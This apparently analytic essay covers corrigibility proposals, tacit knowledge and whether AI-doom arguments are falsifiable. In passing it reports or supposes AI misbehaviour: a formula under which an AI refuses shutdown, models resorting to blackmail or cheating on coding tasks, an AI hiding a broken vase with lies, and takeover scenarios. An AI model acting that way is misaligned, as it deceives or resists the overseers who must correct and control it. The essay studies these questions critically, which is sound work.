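where empowerment is how much the AI increases the person's power compared with doing nothing. Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and measures how close her values stay to what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. It is there to discourage brainwashing. *Corrigibility Should Be an AI's Only Goal*, a summary of the proposal, puts this as empowerment times low impact.

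Harms listed faults immediately after writing down the equation. The similarity term would penalize an AI for discussing the history of philosophy with someone, because that might change her values for the better. The equation doesn't make the AI safe if its picture of the world is mistaken, or specify what it should do if the person dies. When he extended the measure over time, the AI might refuse an order to shut down to stay useful to her future self. He warned that it would be a grave mistake to build the equation into the training of an AGI, and thought carefully chosen examples of corrigible behaviour would be safer.

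In 2025 he announced the worst fault, which he had previously missed. The formula defines power as the difference between two terms, so an AI can raise it by lowering the second term. Suppose that outcomes score between −100 and 100, and that the AI can tell whether a person's orders match her real values. When they don't match, it carries out the orders perfectly. When they do match, it produces something that nearly everyone would hate. The first term pairs orders based on one set of values with a person who holds another, so the orders almost never match her values and the term stays near 100. The second term takes orders and real values from the same set, so it falls from about 0 to about −100. The measured power doubles, but real people's orders usually do match their values, so in practice the AI would usually produce the outcome that nearly everyone hates.

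Harms advised people to discard the formalism except as a cautionary tale. He added that none of the researchers who read it seemed to have noticed the problem, and that as far as he knew nobody else at MIRI had seriously checked the mathematics. His rejection of the equation is easy to judge because he had said in advance that it was not what he meant, and then showed exactly where it differs from his idea. He still thinks corrigibility is the right target, but the informal proposal no longer has a formal version to support it. *AI Corrigibility Debate* reports that the researcher Jeremy Gillen, whose criticisms helped change Harms's mind on other points, doubts that attempting corrigibility would make a superintelligence behave better on an early try. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Harms recorded in October 2025, wrote that essentially no experiments had followed.

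### Newer proposals

Several recent papers restore requirements that the off-switch game left out. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, claims the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game. His agent has five separate utility functions. The first four concern deferring to people, keeping the switch accessible, telling the truth and having little impact on the world. The fifth scores performance on the task and has an upper limit. The functions' weights are far enough apart that no amount of success at the task can make up for failing to defer.

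This covers much more of the 2015 list, but "complete" refers only to the game. To apply the theorem to a real system, someone must first get that system to pursue these five scores in that order, and as Turner pointed out, training an agent on a reward need not make it pursue that reward. Soares and colleagues also distrusted rules against deception, because an agent with other incentives to mislead people would look for ways to do so that the rule's definition of "deception" does not cover. Nayebi's ranking makes the rule outweigh the task but does not fix this problem with the definition.

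*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) is closer to the old idea of compensating the agent. It has the agent predict the reward it would get if it could block an update to its goals without penalty, then uses that prediction to set the reward for accepting the update. An agent that expects a reward of 100 from blocking the update therefore gains nothing by blocking it. A modified version extends corrigibility to any new agents that the first one creates, which the 2015 correction failed to do. The paper reports that agents learned corrigible goals in two experiments, both in gridworlds (simple simulations on a grid of squares).

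*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), which also studies robots that learn from people, proves a limit on what such a robot can infer when the human's best action for her real goal is also a best action for some other goal. Suppose only one action suits her real goal, while that action and one other would suit a rival goal equally well. A robot that starts at even odds and sees her take the shared action can reach only 2/3 confidence in the right goal. This makes full updating harder than the objection assumes, at least from a single action. It doesn't guarantee that the robot will defer, because the robot may stop learning while it still favours the wrong goal.

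*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions "without inappropriately influencing them". This wording brings back the demand about manipulation, along with the difficulty Harms met when his similarity term could not distinguish a philosophy lesson from brainwashing. A formal version has to specify which influences are inappropriate, and people agree less readily on clear cases of inappropriate influence than on whether a robot has disabled its switch.

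## The defence that the insight is tacit

Harms could tell a philosophy lesson from brainwashing, although his equation could not. People often judge cases correctly without being able to state the rule they are using, and some alignment researchers think that much of what they know about the problem is like this. *Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that a person can use but cannot fully put into words. Someone who appeals to it against a formal critic needs three premises:

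1. Experts cannot fully state some of what they know.
2. Some alignment researchers have knowledge of this kind about advanced AI.
3. People who write formal versions without that knowledge test the wrong claim.

If all three are true, an originator can fairly disown one careful formal version after another and never offer a better one.

### What people learn from each other

The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he wrote that we can know more than we can tell. You can pick a friend's face out of a crowd, but you probably couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. Cyclists also follow a rule that Polanyi worked out, but they don't know it and nobody learns to ride from it. A rider who starts to fall to one side steers to that side, and for a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the turn he needs is inversely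 proportional to the square of his speed.

Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, thought that physicists learn their theories in a similar way. In a 1970 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he noted that students often read a chapter, believe they have understood it, and then can't solve the problems at the end. They know Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration, F = ma. But for a falling stone the law becomes

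mg = m · d²s/dt²,

and for a pendulum it becomes

mg · sin θ = −ml · d²θ/dt².

The general formula does not tell a student how to get to either of these. According to Kuhn, students learn by working through solved examples until they can see a new problem as similar to an old one.

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins looked for tacit knowledge in laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had already built one, and descriptions of the design were in print. Collins reported in 1974 that he had found nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had been in touch with people who had built one, and advice from a go-between who had not built one was not enough. For example, the wires between the capacitors and the electrodes had to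 be short. A builder who copied the layout of a working laser could get this right without knowing that it mattered, and so could not have told anyone else.

Collins later distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge, and they differ in whether anyone could write them down:

- *Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could write down but haven't, because they are keeping it secret, don't realize what the reader lacks, or haven't noticed it themselves. The length of the wires is an example.
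- *Somatic* tacit knowledge is in the body. A scientist can describe what a cyclist does, as Polanyi did, but a learner can't use the description while riding.
- *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, such as knowing how to cycle in the traffic of a particular city. Collins thinks that people can acquire it only by taking part in the community's life, and that nobody knows how to write it down.

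Only the third kind supports the first premise in its strongest sense.

### Thurston's defence of informal understanding

*On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (Thurston, 1994) suggests that mathematicians rely on tacit knowledge even though they publish their proofs. William Thurston, a leading geometer, thought the first question should be how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems. Someone who proves a significant theorem can often explain the solution to a colleague in the same subfield within minutes. Explaining it to a roomful of specialists takes an hour-long talk, and the written version runs to 15 or 20 pages. Thurston's explanation is that authors translate their ideas into symbols and logic, which readers then have to translate back.

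Thurston was also defending himself. In 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had warned mathematicians against announcing results based on intuition and leaving the proofs to others. One of their examples was Thurston's work on geometrization, which concerns how to cut three-dimensional spaces into pieces that each have a standard geometry. They called it "A grand insight delivered with beautiful but insufficient hints", and complained that he had never fully published the proof. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people who quote Thurston's essay often forget this background. Hanna and Larvor's *As Thurston Says* (2020) warns against treating isolated quotations from the essay as evidence of how all mathematicians work, and contrasts the essay with equally distinguished mathematicians' very different accounts of their practice.

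Jaffe and Quinn (1994), in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, praised Thurston's essay but were not persuaded. They replied that he might well get all the understanding he needed through informal channels, but that he was "a mathematician of extraordinary power" and should be careful about generalizing from his own experience to what others need.

Thurston's account supports the first premise because it shows that a complete formal text can be a poor way to convey an idea. It gives less support to anyone who wants others to accept a conclusion based on an insight. The colleagues who learned from Thurston in conversation could try to prove things with what he had told them, and others eventually published full proofs of the theorem that Jaffe and Quinn had complained about.

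### What the originators say they know

Yudkowsky claims to have a skill of this kind in *AGI Ruin*. He writes that reading the list and nodding along does not make someone a core alignment researcher, because that takes the ability to write it from scratch without prompting. He calls his ability to notice fatal problems without first hearing about them "an opaque piece of cognitive machinery", and says he does not know how to train others to do it.

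He had said more about the difficulty in a written debate in September 2021 with Richard Ngo, who doubts that intelligence has an exact definition. They disagreed about whether an AI could be much better than people at science without being inclined to take over the world. Yudkowsky thought that the two abilities draw on the same underlying patterns of thought. When Ngo asked what they had in common, Yudkowsky answered that he had tried to explain this to other people and mostly failed, that grasping the idea might take homework exercises, and that "I have not figured out the homework exercises."

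To show what he meant, Yudkowsky retold the physicist Richard Feynman's story about students in Brazil who had learned that light becomes polarized when it reflects off "a medium with an index", but did not realize that this applied to sunlight reflecting off water. Yudkowsky thinks people learn his ideas about goal-directed thinking in the same way, as a formula that they don't recognize in new cases. He told Ngo that two examples, human intelligence and natural selection, had not been enough for him to see the general pattern either. He saw it only after working out a third, a story about a time machine that made history consistent by steering people towards particular events.

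This closely resembles Kuhn's account of how students learn physics. But Kuhn's students have a textbook full of exercises with known answers, and Yudkowsky said he could not provide one. The problem came up again in a second debate, when Ngo asked what a utility function is defined over. Yudkowsky said that to understand the concept as he does, Ngo would need to do exercises "I don't know how to prescribe". He then suggested one anyway, which was to take an agent whose choices supposedly don't fit expected utility, work out how to pump money from it, and do this a few dozen times.

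Two years later, some readers of Thornley's essay did roughly that exercise and failed to pump money from agents with gaps in their preferences. Yudkowsky presumably expected the exercise to lead people to his view. Because he had put it into words, others could try it, and they found an exception he had not mentioned.

In the 2017 talk where he discussed Mickey Mouse's broom, Soares said that his main reason for thinking alignment is difficult was his experience of working on the problems. Bensinger quotes this in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* and says that it is largely MIRI's reason too, but adds that they can say more about what some of the difficulties are.

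None of them claims to know something that nobody could ever write down. Yudkowsky blames his "current abilities" as an explainer and thinks better exercises might work. In Collins's terms, this makes the knowledge relational. The defence is therefore reasonable while an idea's originator is still learning to explain it. But it gets weaker the longer he fails, because one possible reason for the failure is that the idea is partly wrong.

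### When to trust an expert's intuition

People can also feel that they have tacit knowledge when they have none. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long held opposing views of expert intuition. Kahneman studied errors of judgement, and Klein studied people such as fire commanders who make good decisions very quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that some signs reliably go with some outcomes, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback. They added that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

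Nurses who care for premature babies meet both conditions. Experienced ones could sometimes tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood tests showed it, but at first they could not explain how. Interviewers then asked them about particular cases and listed the signs the nurses had noticed, some of which were not in the medical literature. People who pick individual stocks or forecast politics years ahead do not meet the conditions, however experienced they are.

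Nobody has practiced with AI systems far more capable than people. The subject may still be regular, and Yudkowsky thinks the principles behind intelligence are simple. But the second condition requires feedback, and by his own account the decisive feedback would kill everyone. He writes in *AGI Ruin* that people who are brilliant in fields with tight feedback may do badly in alignment, and that the field has no way to recognize real progress. Both remarks are reasons to be careful about anyone's intuition on alignment, including Yudkowsky's.

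Yudkowsky can reply that researchers get feedback whenever a proposed solution fails. He told Ngo that perhaps the only way to make someone see why corrigibility is unnatural is to have them repeatedly try to design an agent that allows its own shutdown, and to show them how each design goes wrong. He would include Russell's approach, which underlies the off-switch game. This feedback is quick and often clear. Soares and colleagues didn't need a superintelligence to learn that their correction was inadequate, because they could work out that the corrected agent would build an arm to press the button after tails. Someone who has watched dozens of designs fail has probably learned to spot flaws that a newcomer would miss.

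The skill may not extend to the claims that matter most. Kahneman and Klein pointed out that professionals can have expertise in some of their tasks and none in others, and may not notice where it stops. A researcher who has seen many designs fail has learned about designs of that sort, and MIRI's were mostly expected utility maximizers. Yudkowsky acknowledged the problem when he complained to Ngo that students who did the exercises would simply propose an agent that is good at its work but doesn't use explicit expected utilities. He would then have to teach them that any capable mind relies on the same structure. The failed designs can't confirm this, because they had that structure from the start. Thornley, for one, blames the failures on MIRI's assumption of complete preferences.

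Collins met a similar difficulty when he turned from laser builders to physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. Laser builders could tell who had the skill, because a working TEA laser could vaporize concrete. A good gravitational-wave detector was one that gave the right result, but physicists in the 1970s disagreed about what that was, so they couldn't identify the skilled experimenters without first settling the question the experiments were supposed to answer. Alignment researchers who disagree about superintelligence are in much the same position.

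### The corrigibility challenge

If some researchers have a tacit skill, they should be able to recognize it in each other's work, and some of their students should acquire it. In June 2022 Yudkowsky set a challenge that bears on both predictions. The top-rated comment on *AGI Ruin* claimed that many other people could have written such a list, and someone asked him why he had never invited them to try. In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (Yudkowsky, 2022), he answered that he didn't really believe in tests like that, and that he would fail many tests built around something another person found easy. But since people had asked, he invited them to write down principles for making an AI corrigible. His example of such a principle was "myopia", meaning roughly that the AI looks only a short way ahead. He was writing his own list in one afternoon, for a novel he was publishing online,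 and readers had about a day to write a better one.

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, wrote a list of fifteen principles in about 40 minutes. They included penalising the AI for acquiring resources, setting tripwires that carry a large penalty, and having small, fast external systems watch for unusual behaviour. One reader called it the "Best list so far". Another objected to the third principle, that the AI should ultimately want not to exist, because a powerful AI with that goal might make sure that nobody could ever rebuild it, for instance by destroying everything. So at least one reader could spot a fatal flaw without Yudkowsky's help.

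Paul Christiano, who has long disagreed with Yudkowsky about how hard alignment is, declined to write a list. He thought a set of principles was the wrong level of abstraction and predicted that the result would come down to "a question of taste". He offered what he considered a more useful idea. Suppose an AI breaks a vase while cleaning your house. It could tell you, clean up and keep quiet, make a clumsy attempt to hide the damage, or buy an identical vase and lie about it convincingly. Your ratings would fall from the first option to the third, but you would give the fourth top marks because you would never find out. Christiano concluded that corrigible and incorrigible behaviour form two groups separated by poorly rated behaviour, so there is a real boundary to look for. Another participant wrote a list but said he did not know which concept Yudkowsky meant by "corrigibility", or whether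 it was a single concept at all.

The exercise was too informal to settle much. Yudkowsky did not say beforehand what would make one list better than another, and everyone knew who had written what. A stricter test would be easy to run. He could name five people he thinks have the skill, and someone could give them six anonymous lists, including his, all rewritten in the same style. If the judges were only guessing, the probability that all five would choose his would be (1/6)⁵, or 1 in 7,776. A unanimous choice of his list would be strong evidence that they recognize something in common. But that might only be a shared taste, since people who have read the same essays for years tend to admire the same things.

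Two other texts give a little more evidence on whether the ideas can be passed on. *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* is a longer explanation of Kulveit's notes that someone else wrote in about three hours, and it includes a warning that it might not represent his thoughts accurately. In *A case for AI alignment being difficult*, a writer who learned much of the case from Yudkowsky restates it in different terms, and expects to do well in an "ideological Turing test" on the subject. To pass such a test, a person has to state someone else's view so well that judges can't tell them from a real believer. Nobody seems to have run one, but it would be a good way to find out how much of Yudkowsky's view people can learn from text.

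### What someone with tacit knowledge can still do

The third premise is sometimes true. Yudkowsky told Ngo that people who haven't done enough exercises tend to think only the crisp, formal version in the textbook is real. They are like an inventor who asks why his engine should obey the laws of thermodynamics when it is nothing like the idealized engine physicists use to teach those laws. A critic could make this mistake with the coherence arguments by refuting one theorem and assuming that this also refutes the broader reasons for expecting goal-directed AI.

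But a physicist can do more than tell the inventor that he lacks a feel for the subject. She has an exact law, and with some work she can show him which part of his machine won't do what he says. Yudkowsky does not claim to be able to do this. In the second debate with Ngo, he said that if this were a matter of thermodynamics, he would simply say the machine was impossible and they would not be having the debate.

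Someone whose knowledge is tacit can still point to the faulty step in another person's version of it. The nurses could pick out the sick baby before they could describe the signs, and Yudkowsky can similarly pick out sentences that misstate his view. Ngo's summary of Yudkowsky's position for the first debate said that our alignment techniques "will not be good enough". Yudkowsky objected that this was an unconditional prediction of failure, and that he meant only that people were not on course to succeed. Ngo added "on our current trajectory", and Yudkowsky accepted the correction. Yudkowsky also asked Ngo to predict some of his answers. When Ngo guessed why Yudkowsky thought scientific research would be more dangerous to automate than theorem-proving, he got one of the reasons right and came close to another. Ngo evidently learned a good deal of the view from conversation while still disagreeing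 with it.

People who formalize an argument can use the same method. They can send the originator a draft, ask which line is wrong, and revise that line. If he accepts each line and still rejects the conclusion, he has to say which inference fails. If he rejects the whole draft but won't say where it goes wrong, they can't improve it, and nobody else can tell whether the draft or the original idea is wrong.

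Someone with tacit knowledge can also make predictions, as the nurses did. Yudkowsky made some in the debate. For example, he suspected that adding more layers to systems like GPT-3 would not be enough to produce a true AGI. Ngo wanted successful predictions from the theory behind Yudkowsky's view, which are harder to provide.

At one point Yudkowsky told Ngo that anyone who doesn't know what proving theorems requires will underestimate how closely that ability is tied to others, such as manipulating people, so Ngo should raise his estimate even without knowing the details. Ngo replied that ignorance can also bias people the other way, because we tend to lump abilities together when we don't know how they work. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would assume that any thinking being must both see and hear. So it isn't clear which way Ngo should adjust.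 To accept Yudkowsky's correction, he would already have to believe that Yudkowsky understands the subject.

The defence excuses an originator from defining every term before he speaks. He can reject a formal version without having a better one ready, as Gödel did with Church's definition of computability. He can also fairly ask a critic to work through some examples first. But he still has to say which step of the formal version is wrong, and he can't expect people who lack the insight to share his confidence. They have to judge him by how often he turns out to be right, as a hospital manager judges a nurse by how often tests confirm her judgments.

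## The charge that the argument cannot be tested

People can judge an expert by his track record only if he makes forecasts that could turn out wrong. Critics say that the argument for ruin yields no such forecasts until it is too late to act on them. They often add the older complaint that nobody has stated the argument exactly, but an argument can have either fault without the other.

Writing out an argument's premises does not make it testable, and evidence may refute an argument that is stated loosely. The small model of shutdown is exact, but its result follows from its assumptions by arithmetic, so observations can bear only on its bridging claim. Bensinger and Yudkowsky's expectation that AI would not handle language so well so early was less precise, but GPT-4 showed it was wrong.

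### The book and the essay against it

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. According to a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious messages and might turn against AI if someone made the case bluntly. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Resources for Introduction*, part of the book's online supplement, that they wrote the book to cover "the entire core argument", so a critic can fairly treat the book as the case to answer.

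Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu answered the book's argument that November in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run Mechanize, an AI company whose work is indefensible if the book is right, and they begin by saying that their critics think this work will destroy the world. They therefore have an interest in the book being wrong. But Barnett had made much of the same charge in 2024, before the company existed, in a comment on MIRI's plans for public communication. He put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20 percent, and thought several people at MIRI put it above 80. He argued that anyone whose model supports such a confident forecast should be able to use it to predict something new about the years before the disaster.

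In paraphrase, the 2025 charge runs:

1. Yudkowsky and Soares do not set out their premises, and rely on parables and analogies.
2. Their theory is about AI trained by methods like today's, so it should have consequences for today's AI.
3. They make no testable predictions about today's AI.
4. When new evidence seems to go against them, they say that their theory was always compatible with it.
5. Their theory is therefore unfalsifiable.

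The three critics do not ask to see a hostile superintelligence, which they agree would be unreasonable.

The first premise fairly describes the book's style, but readers have found premises in the book. S.K., a LessWrong user who annotated the essay passage by passage, thought the book's arguments were easy to condense and summarized them chapter by chapter. The summary includes the claims that an AI's goals will at best correlate with what training reinforced, and that nobody has anything to test an alignment method on before it has to work. The reviewer in The Argument counted three explicit premises, which the book argues at length, and two implicit ones that it barely argues for. A reviewer in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, thought the thesis depended on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity,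 and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. These readers disagree about how to divide up the argument, but none found it too vague to assess.

### What today's systems show

The book's online supplement does cite current AI systems as evidence. It lists six kinds of bad behaviour, including an Anthropic model that resorted to blackmail, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares say one would expect this if AIs have "alien drives", but not if it were easy to make them nice. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu reply that everything on the list is distinctly human, and point out that Hitler was a real person.

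Neither theory is definite enough for the list to decide between them. Instrumental convergence predicts that an agent with almost any goal might use blackmail to stay in operation, so the blackmail is weak evidence about whether the goal behind it was human. Language models also learn from human writing, so nearly anything they do will resemble something a person has done, and the essay does not specify what would count as alien. S.K. suggests GPT-4o's spiral-obsessed persona as a candidate, since few people share that obsession. S.K. also notes that Grok had apparently only been instructed not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and hardly anyone would respond to that by becoming MechaHitler. A reader of the essay's Effective Altruism Forum copy thought the question was a distraction, because a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too.

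The critics' own evidence is that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers trained these systems until they said friendly things, so their friendliness is little evidence of what is going on inside them. Barnett and his colleagues compare this to suspecting a co-worker who brings in homemade cookies of planning to poison the office.

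Each side is partly right, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a friendly AI behaves well 99.9 percent of the time, and that an AI with other goals, trained to seem friendly, does so 99 percent of the time. One instance of good behaviour multiplies the odds that the AI is friendly by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. One instance of bad behaviour divides them by 0.01/0.001, or 10. It is therefore reasonable to give a bad case much more weight than a good one. But about 250 good cases would cancel out a bad one if they were independent, and there are many millions of good cases. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have to argue that the cases are not independent, because the same training produced all of them. That is plausible, but the comparison with the co-worker fails here, since nobody trained her to seem generous. The same caution applies to their six examples, which people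 picked out from an enormous number of conversations and tests.

S.K. adds that no current model could survive without people, let alone take over, so a model that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying yet. If S.K. is right, both theories predict that current models won't try, and the fact that they haven't is not evidence for either theory.

### Predicting the end but not the path

In the supplement's *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain how they can be sure of an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it. Someone playing chess against Stockfish 17, a program far stronger than any human, can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. They expect the same of an AI that steers the real world. As it gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will get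 what it is steering towards.

People who discussed Barnett's 2024 comment offered similar cases. One was a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is (1/2)⁶⁰, less than one in a billion billion. Barnett accepted that some end states are easier to predict than the path to them, but he had not seen a good argument that AI development has such an end state, or that everyone is dead in it. He also asked why the chess match should have all of humanity on one side and all AIs on the other, whether the AI wants to win, and whether winning means killing the loser or just getting more resources.

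The predictions in these examples also depend on evidence available before the outcome. Physicists know the atom's half-life because they have watched half of a large sample decay in a minute. Chess players know that Stockfish will win because of its record in earlier games. One commenter gave the example of an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth. The astronomer may have no idea what colour it is, but can say where in the sky to look for it next week. On this view, we can't expect MIRI to predict everything about the next decade, but a theory that predicts the outcome usually predicts something that happens before it.

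Yudkowsky and Soares think AI is an exception because engineers can test their methods only before AI is able to kill everyone, but the methods have to work on the first try once it is. Good behaviour from an AI too weak to kill everyone would not show that the methods will work on a stronger one.

The essay questions whether the line will be so sharp. It compares future AIs to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world either. According to the essay, AIs at that stage will resist control in some situations and not in others, and developers will be able to see what goes wrong and fix it. S.K. answers with *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form in which a fictional company improves its AIs step by step, but nobody notices that one generation is misaligned until its successor turns against them. However, *AI 2027* also says there would be more reason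 for hope if the AIs that first automate AI research still reason in mostly faithful English, because people would then find misalignment much easier to notice. Researchers could check whether the AIs reason this way before any catastrophe.

The claim in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is falsifiable. If someone built a superintelligence by present methods and people were still alive long afterwards, the claim would be false. People could observe only a refutation, because nobody would be left to record a confirmation. The claim is testable, but it is hard to test safely now. Confidence in it therefore has to come from somewhere else, and Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on an analogy with evolution, which selected for genetic fitness and produced people who like ice cream.

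Critics can test the analogy between natural selection and gradient descent today, and Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu do. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network directly, so it should control the result much more closely. They think training is more like a person's upbringing. Someone raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. This is a good objection, but giving reasons to think that part of the theory is false counts against the claim that the theory is unfalsifiable.

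### Whether the charge applies to both sides

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told Barnett that "unfalsifiable" describes a relation between two theories. If a theory of doom and its rival make the same predictions until it is too late, no evidence before then can favor either one, so it is unfair to call only one of them unfalsifiable. He thought people should instead say that they find the theory of doom unlikely for other reasons and don't expect to see anything that would change their minds.

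Another commenter disagreed, using the claims "Jesus will come again" and "Jesus will not come again". Jesus's return tomorrow would refute the second, but no finite wait can refute the first. Kokotajlo answered that if the first claim gives any chance of a return tomorrow, a day without one is slight evidence against it. He is right about probabilities, since whatever makes one of two rival claims less likely makes the other more likely. But his answer works only if the believer attaches some probability to particular dates or events.

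Barnett did not apply his charge to Kokotajlo, who had published detailed predictions for the next several years. Kokotajlo replied that his views were like MIRI's, but less extreme. If both of them are right, the problem is how MIRI presents its view, not the view itself.

*The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, a question posted on LessWrong, makes a related complaint about Bostrom and Yudkowsky, that they list many routes to extinction and whenever somebody closes one, another appears. A list of alternatives can be falsifiable. If four independent routes each have a 20 percent chance of leading to disaster, the total risk is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent. Closing one route lowers it to 49 percent, and closing two lowers it to 36 percent. The argument becomes unfalsifiable if someone replaces each closed route with a new one and keeps the total at 59 percent. Readers can check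 for this if the list is written down beforehand.

### How much adjustment a theory is allowed

The essay's fourth premise is about adjusting a theory after the fact, which philosophers of science have long discussed. Karl Popper, who made falsifiability famous, wrote in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) that Marx's theory of history was once testable, but that when its predictions failed, Marx's followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. Popper thought this rescued the theory but made it irrefutable.

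He did not object to every adjustment. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's law of gravity. Urbain Le Verrier kept the law, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and worked out where it must be. Astronomers in Berlin looked there in 1846 and found Neptune. Le Verrier's adjustment made the theory easier to test, because astronomers could look for the planet and might not have found it.

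The physicist Pierre Duhem explained in 1906 why such choices are unavoidable. Physicists can't test a hypothesis by itself, because it yields predictions only together with other assumptions, in this case a list of the planets. A failed prediction shows that some part of the group is false, but not which part. Le Verrier later tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another planet, Vulcan. Nobody found it, and this time the fault was in Newton's law.

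Duhem's point applies directly to the argument about chatbots. Let H be the claim that developers have poor control over an AI's goals, and let A be the assumption that poor control would already cause visible trouble in everyday use. Suppose that H and A are independent, that together they guarantee trouble, and that otherwise trouble has an even chance. A pessimist and a sceptic then both see no trouble. With invented starting points, their beliefs change as follows:

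| | H before | H after | A before | A after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 90% | 78% | 60% | 13% |
| Sceptic | 30% | 15% | 60% | 51% |

The pessimist mostly gives up the assumption, while the sceptic's confidence in H falls by half. Both have reasoned correctly from their starting beliefs. But the pessimist has also become less confident in H, so even if the evidence was always compatible with his theory, he would be wrong to say that he has nothing to revise.

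Lakatos, who described monster-barring in mathematics, later proposed a standard for judging a series of adjustments. Scientists in a *research programme* protect a hard core of ideas by changing the assumptions around it. The programme is progressive if the changes lead to predictions of new facts, some of which turn out to be true, and degenerating if they only accommodate facts that others have found. Lakatos thought it could take a long time to tell whether a programme was progressive or degenerating, and that a scientist could reasonably stay with a degenerating one if he kept an honest record of its failures.

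In the second of his 2021 debates with Ngo, Yudkowsky discussed one of his own failures. When he argued with Hanson in 2008, he had concentrated on *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI makes itself smarter and then uses its new abilities to do so again. But companies first got powerful AI by using far more computing power. Yudkowsky called his earlier reasoning a correct argument about the wrong subject matter. Ngo answered that the argument was incorrect because it relied on an unstated premise, that nothing else would make self-improvement less relevant. Yudkowsky replied "Sure" and added that he had learned to say such premises out loud. He still held that a sufficiently smart AGI will improve itself very fast if people lose control of it.

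The Marxists Popper criticized failed to admit their mistakes. Admitting the mistake here is still not enough by Lakatos's standard, because the correction explains what had already happened and does not predict anything new.

### The predictions Ngo asked for

Later in the same debate, Ngo asked for successful predictions based on the theory of expected utility, which underlies much of what Yudkowsky expects from advanced AI. Yudkowsky said there were few, because people had usually already made the same predictions on shallower grounds. Evolutionary psychology predicts that people will enjoy sex, but this impresses nobody because everyone already knew it. Expected utility similarly predicts that people want some things more than others, and that if a regulation stops them from making money in one way, they will look for another.

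Yudkowsky also predicted that if developers train a large neural network until it solves many new kinds of problem, it will tend to divide limited resources between plans roughly as an expected utility maximizer would. Ngo pointed out that he had asked for predictions that had already succeeded. He found it strange that a theory could have such strong implications for things nobody could yet check but none for things people could. He said probability theory had done better, because the central limit theorem, which describes how sums of many independent quantities behave, has led to many new predictions. Yudkowsky answered that by this standard he could claim every algorithm that uses expected utility as a success, which seemed to him too easy.

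They disagreed less about whether old facts can support a theory. Yudkowsky thought people had only two examples of general optimization, natural selection and human beings, and had to reason from them despite already knowing the results. Ngo agreed that fitting known facts counts in a theory's favour, but he worried that people, even very intelligent ones, overestimate how well a beautiful theory fits what they have already seen. He thought advance predictions were almost the only reliable protection against this.

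Yudkowsky said that he allowed for this by being less confident. He reserved "very strong confidence" for detailed theories with confirmed predictions, and otherwise watched for a "miracle", meaning a surprise that made the problem easier. But when Ngo asked how likely a miracle was to save us, Yudkowsky put the chance below 10 percent, mostly because people seemed too unprepared to take advantage of one. That forecast is still confident, and it depends on judgements about institutions as well as on expected utility.

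In another part of the debates, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether GPT-3's abilities were evidence against Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky said they were some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, because Amodei had made something like an advance prediction about them.

Yudkowsky has made at least one forecast that turned out better than a rival's. Christiano, who had offered to bet with him on almost any question about AI, science or technology, recorded their forecasts in 2022. Christiano gave 8 percent, and Yudkowsky at least 16 percent, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. This result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of about two, so the essay's claim that he and Soares never make clear predictions in advance is too strong. But the forecasts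 were about how fast AI improves, which is little evidence of what AIs will want.

### Looking for a test both sides accept

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find observations that would settle more of the disagreement. Twenty-two people took part. The concerned group, all experts in the field, gave a median probability of 20 percent that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly "superforecasters" with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave 0.12 percent. The two groups worked together to find questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the top questions was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

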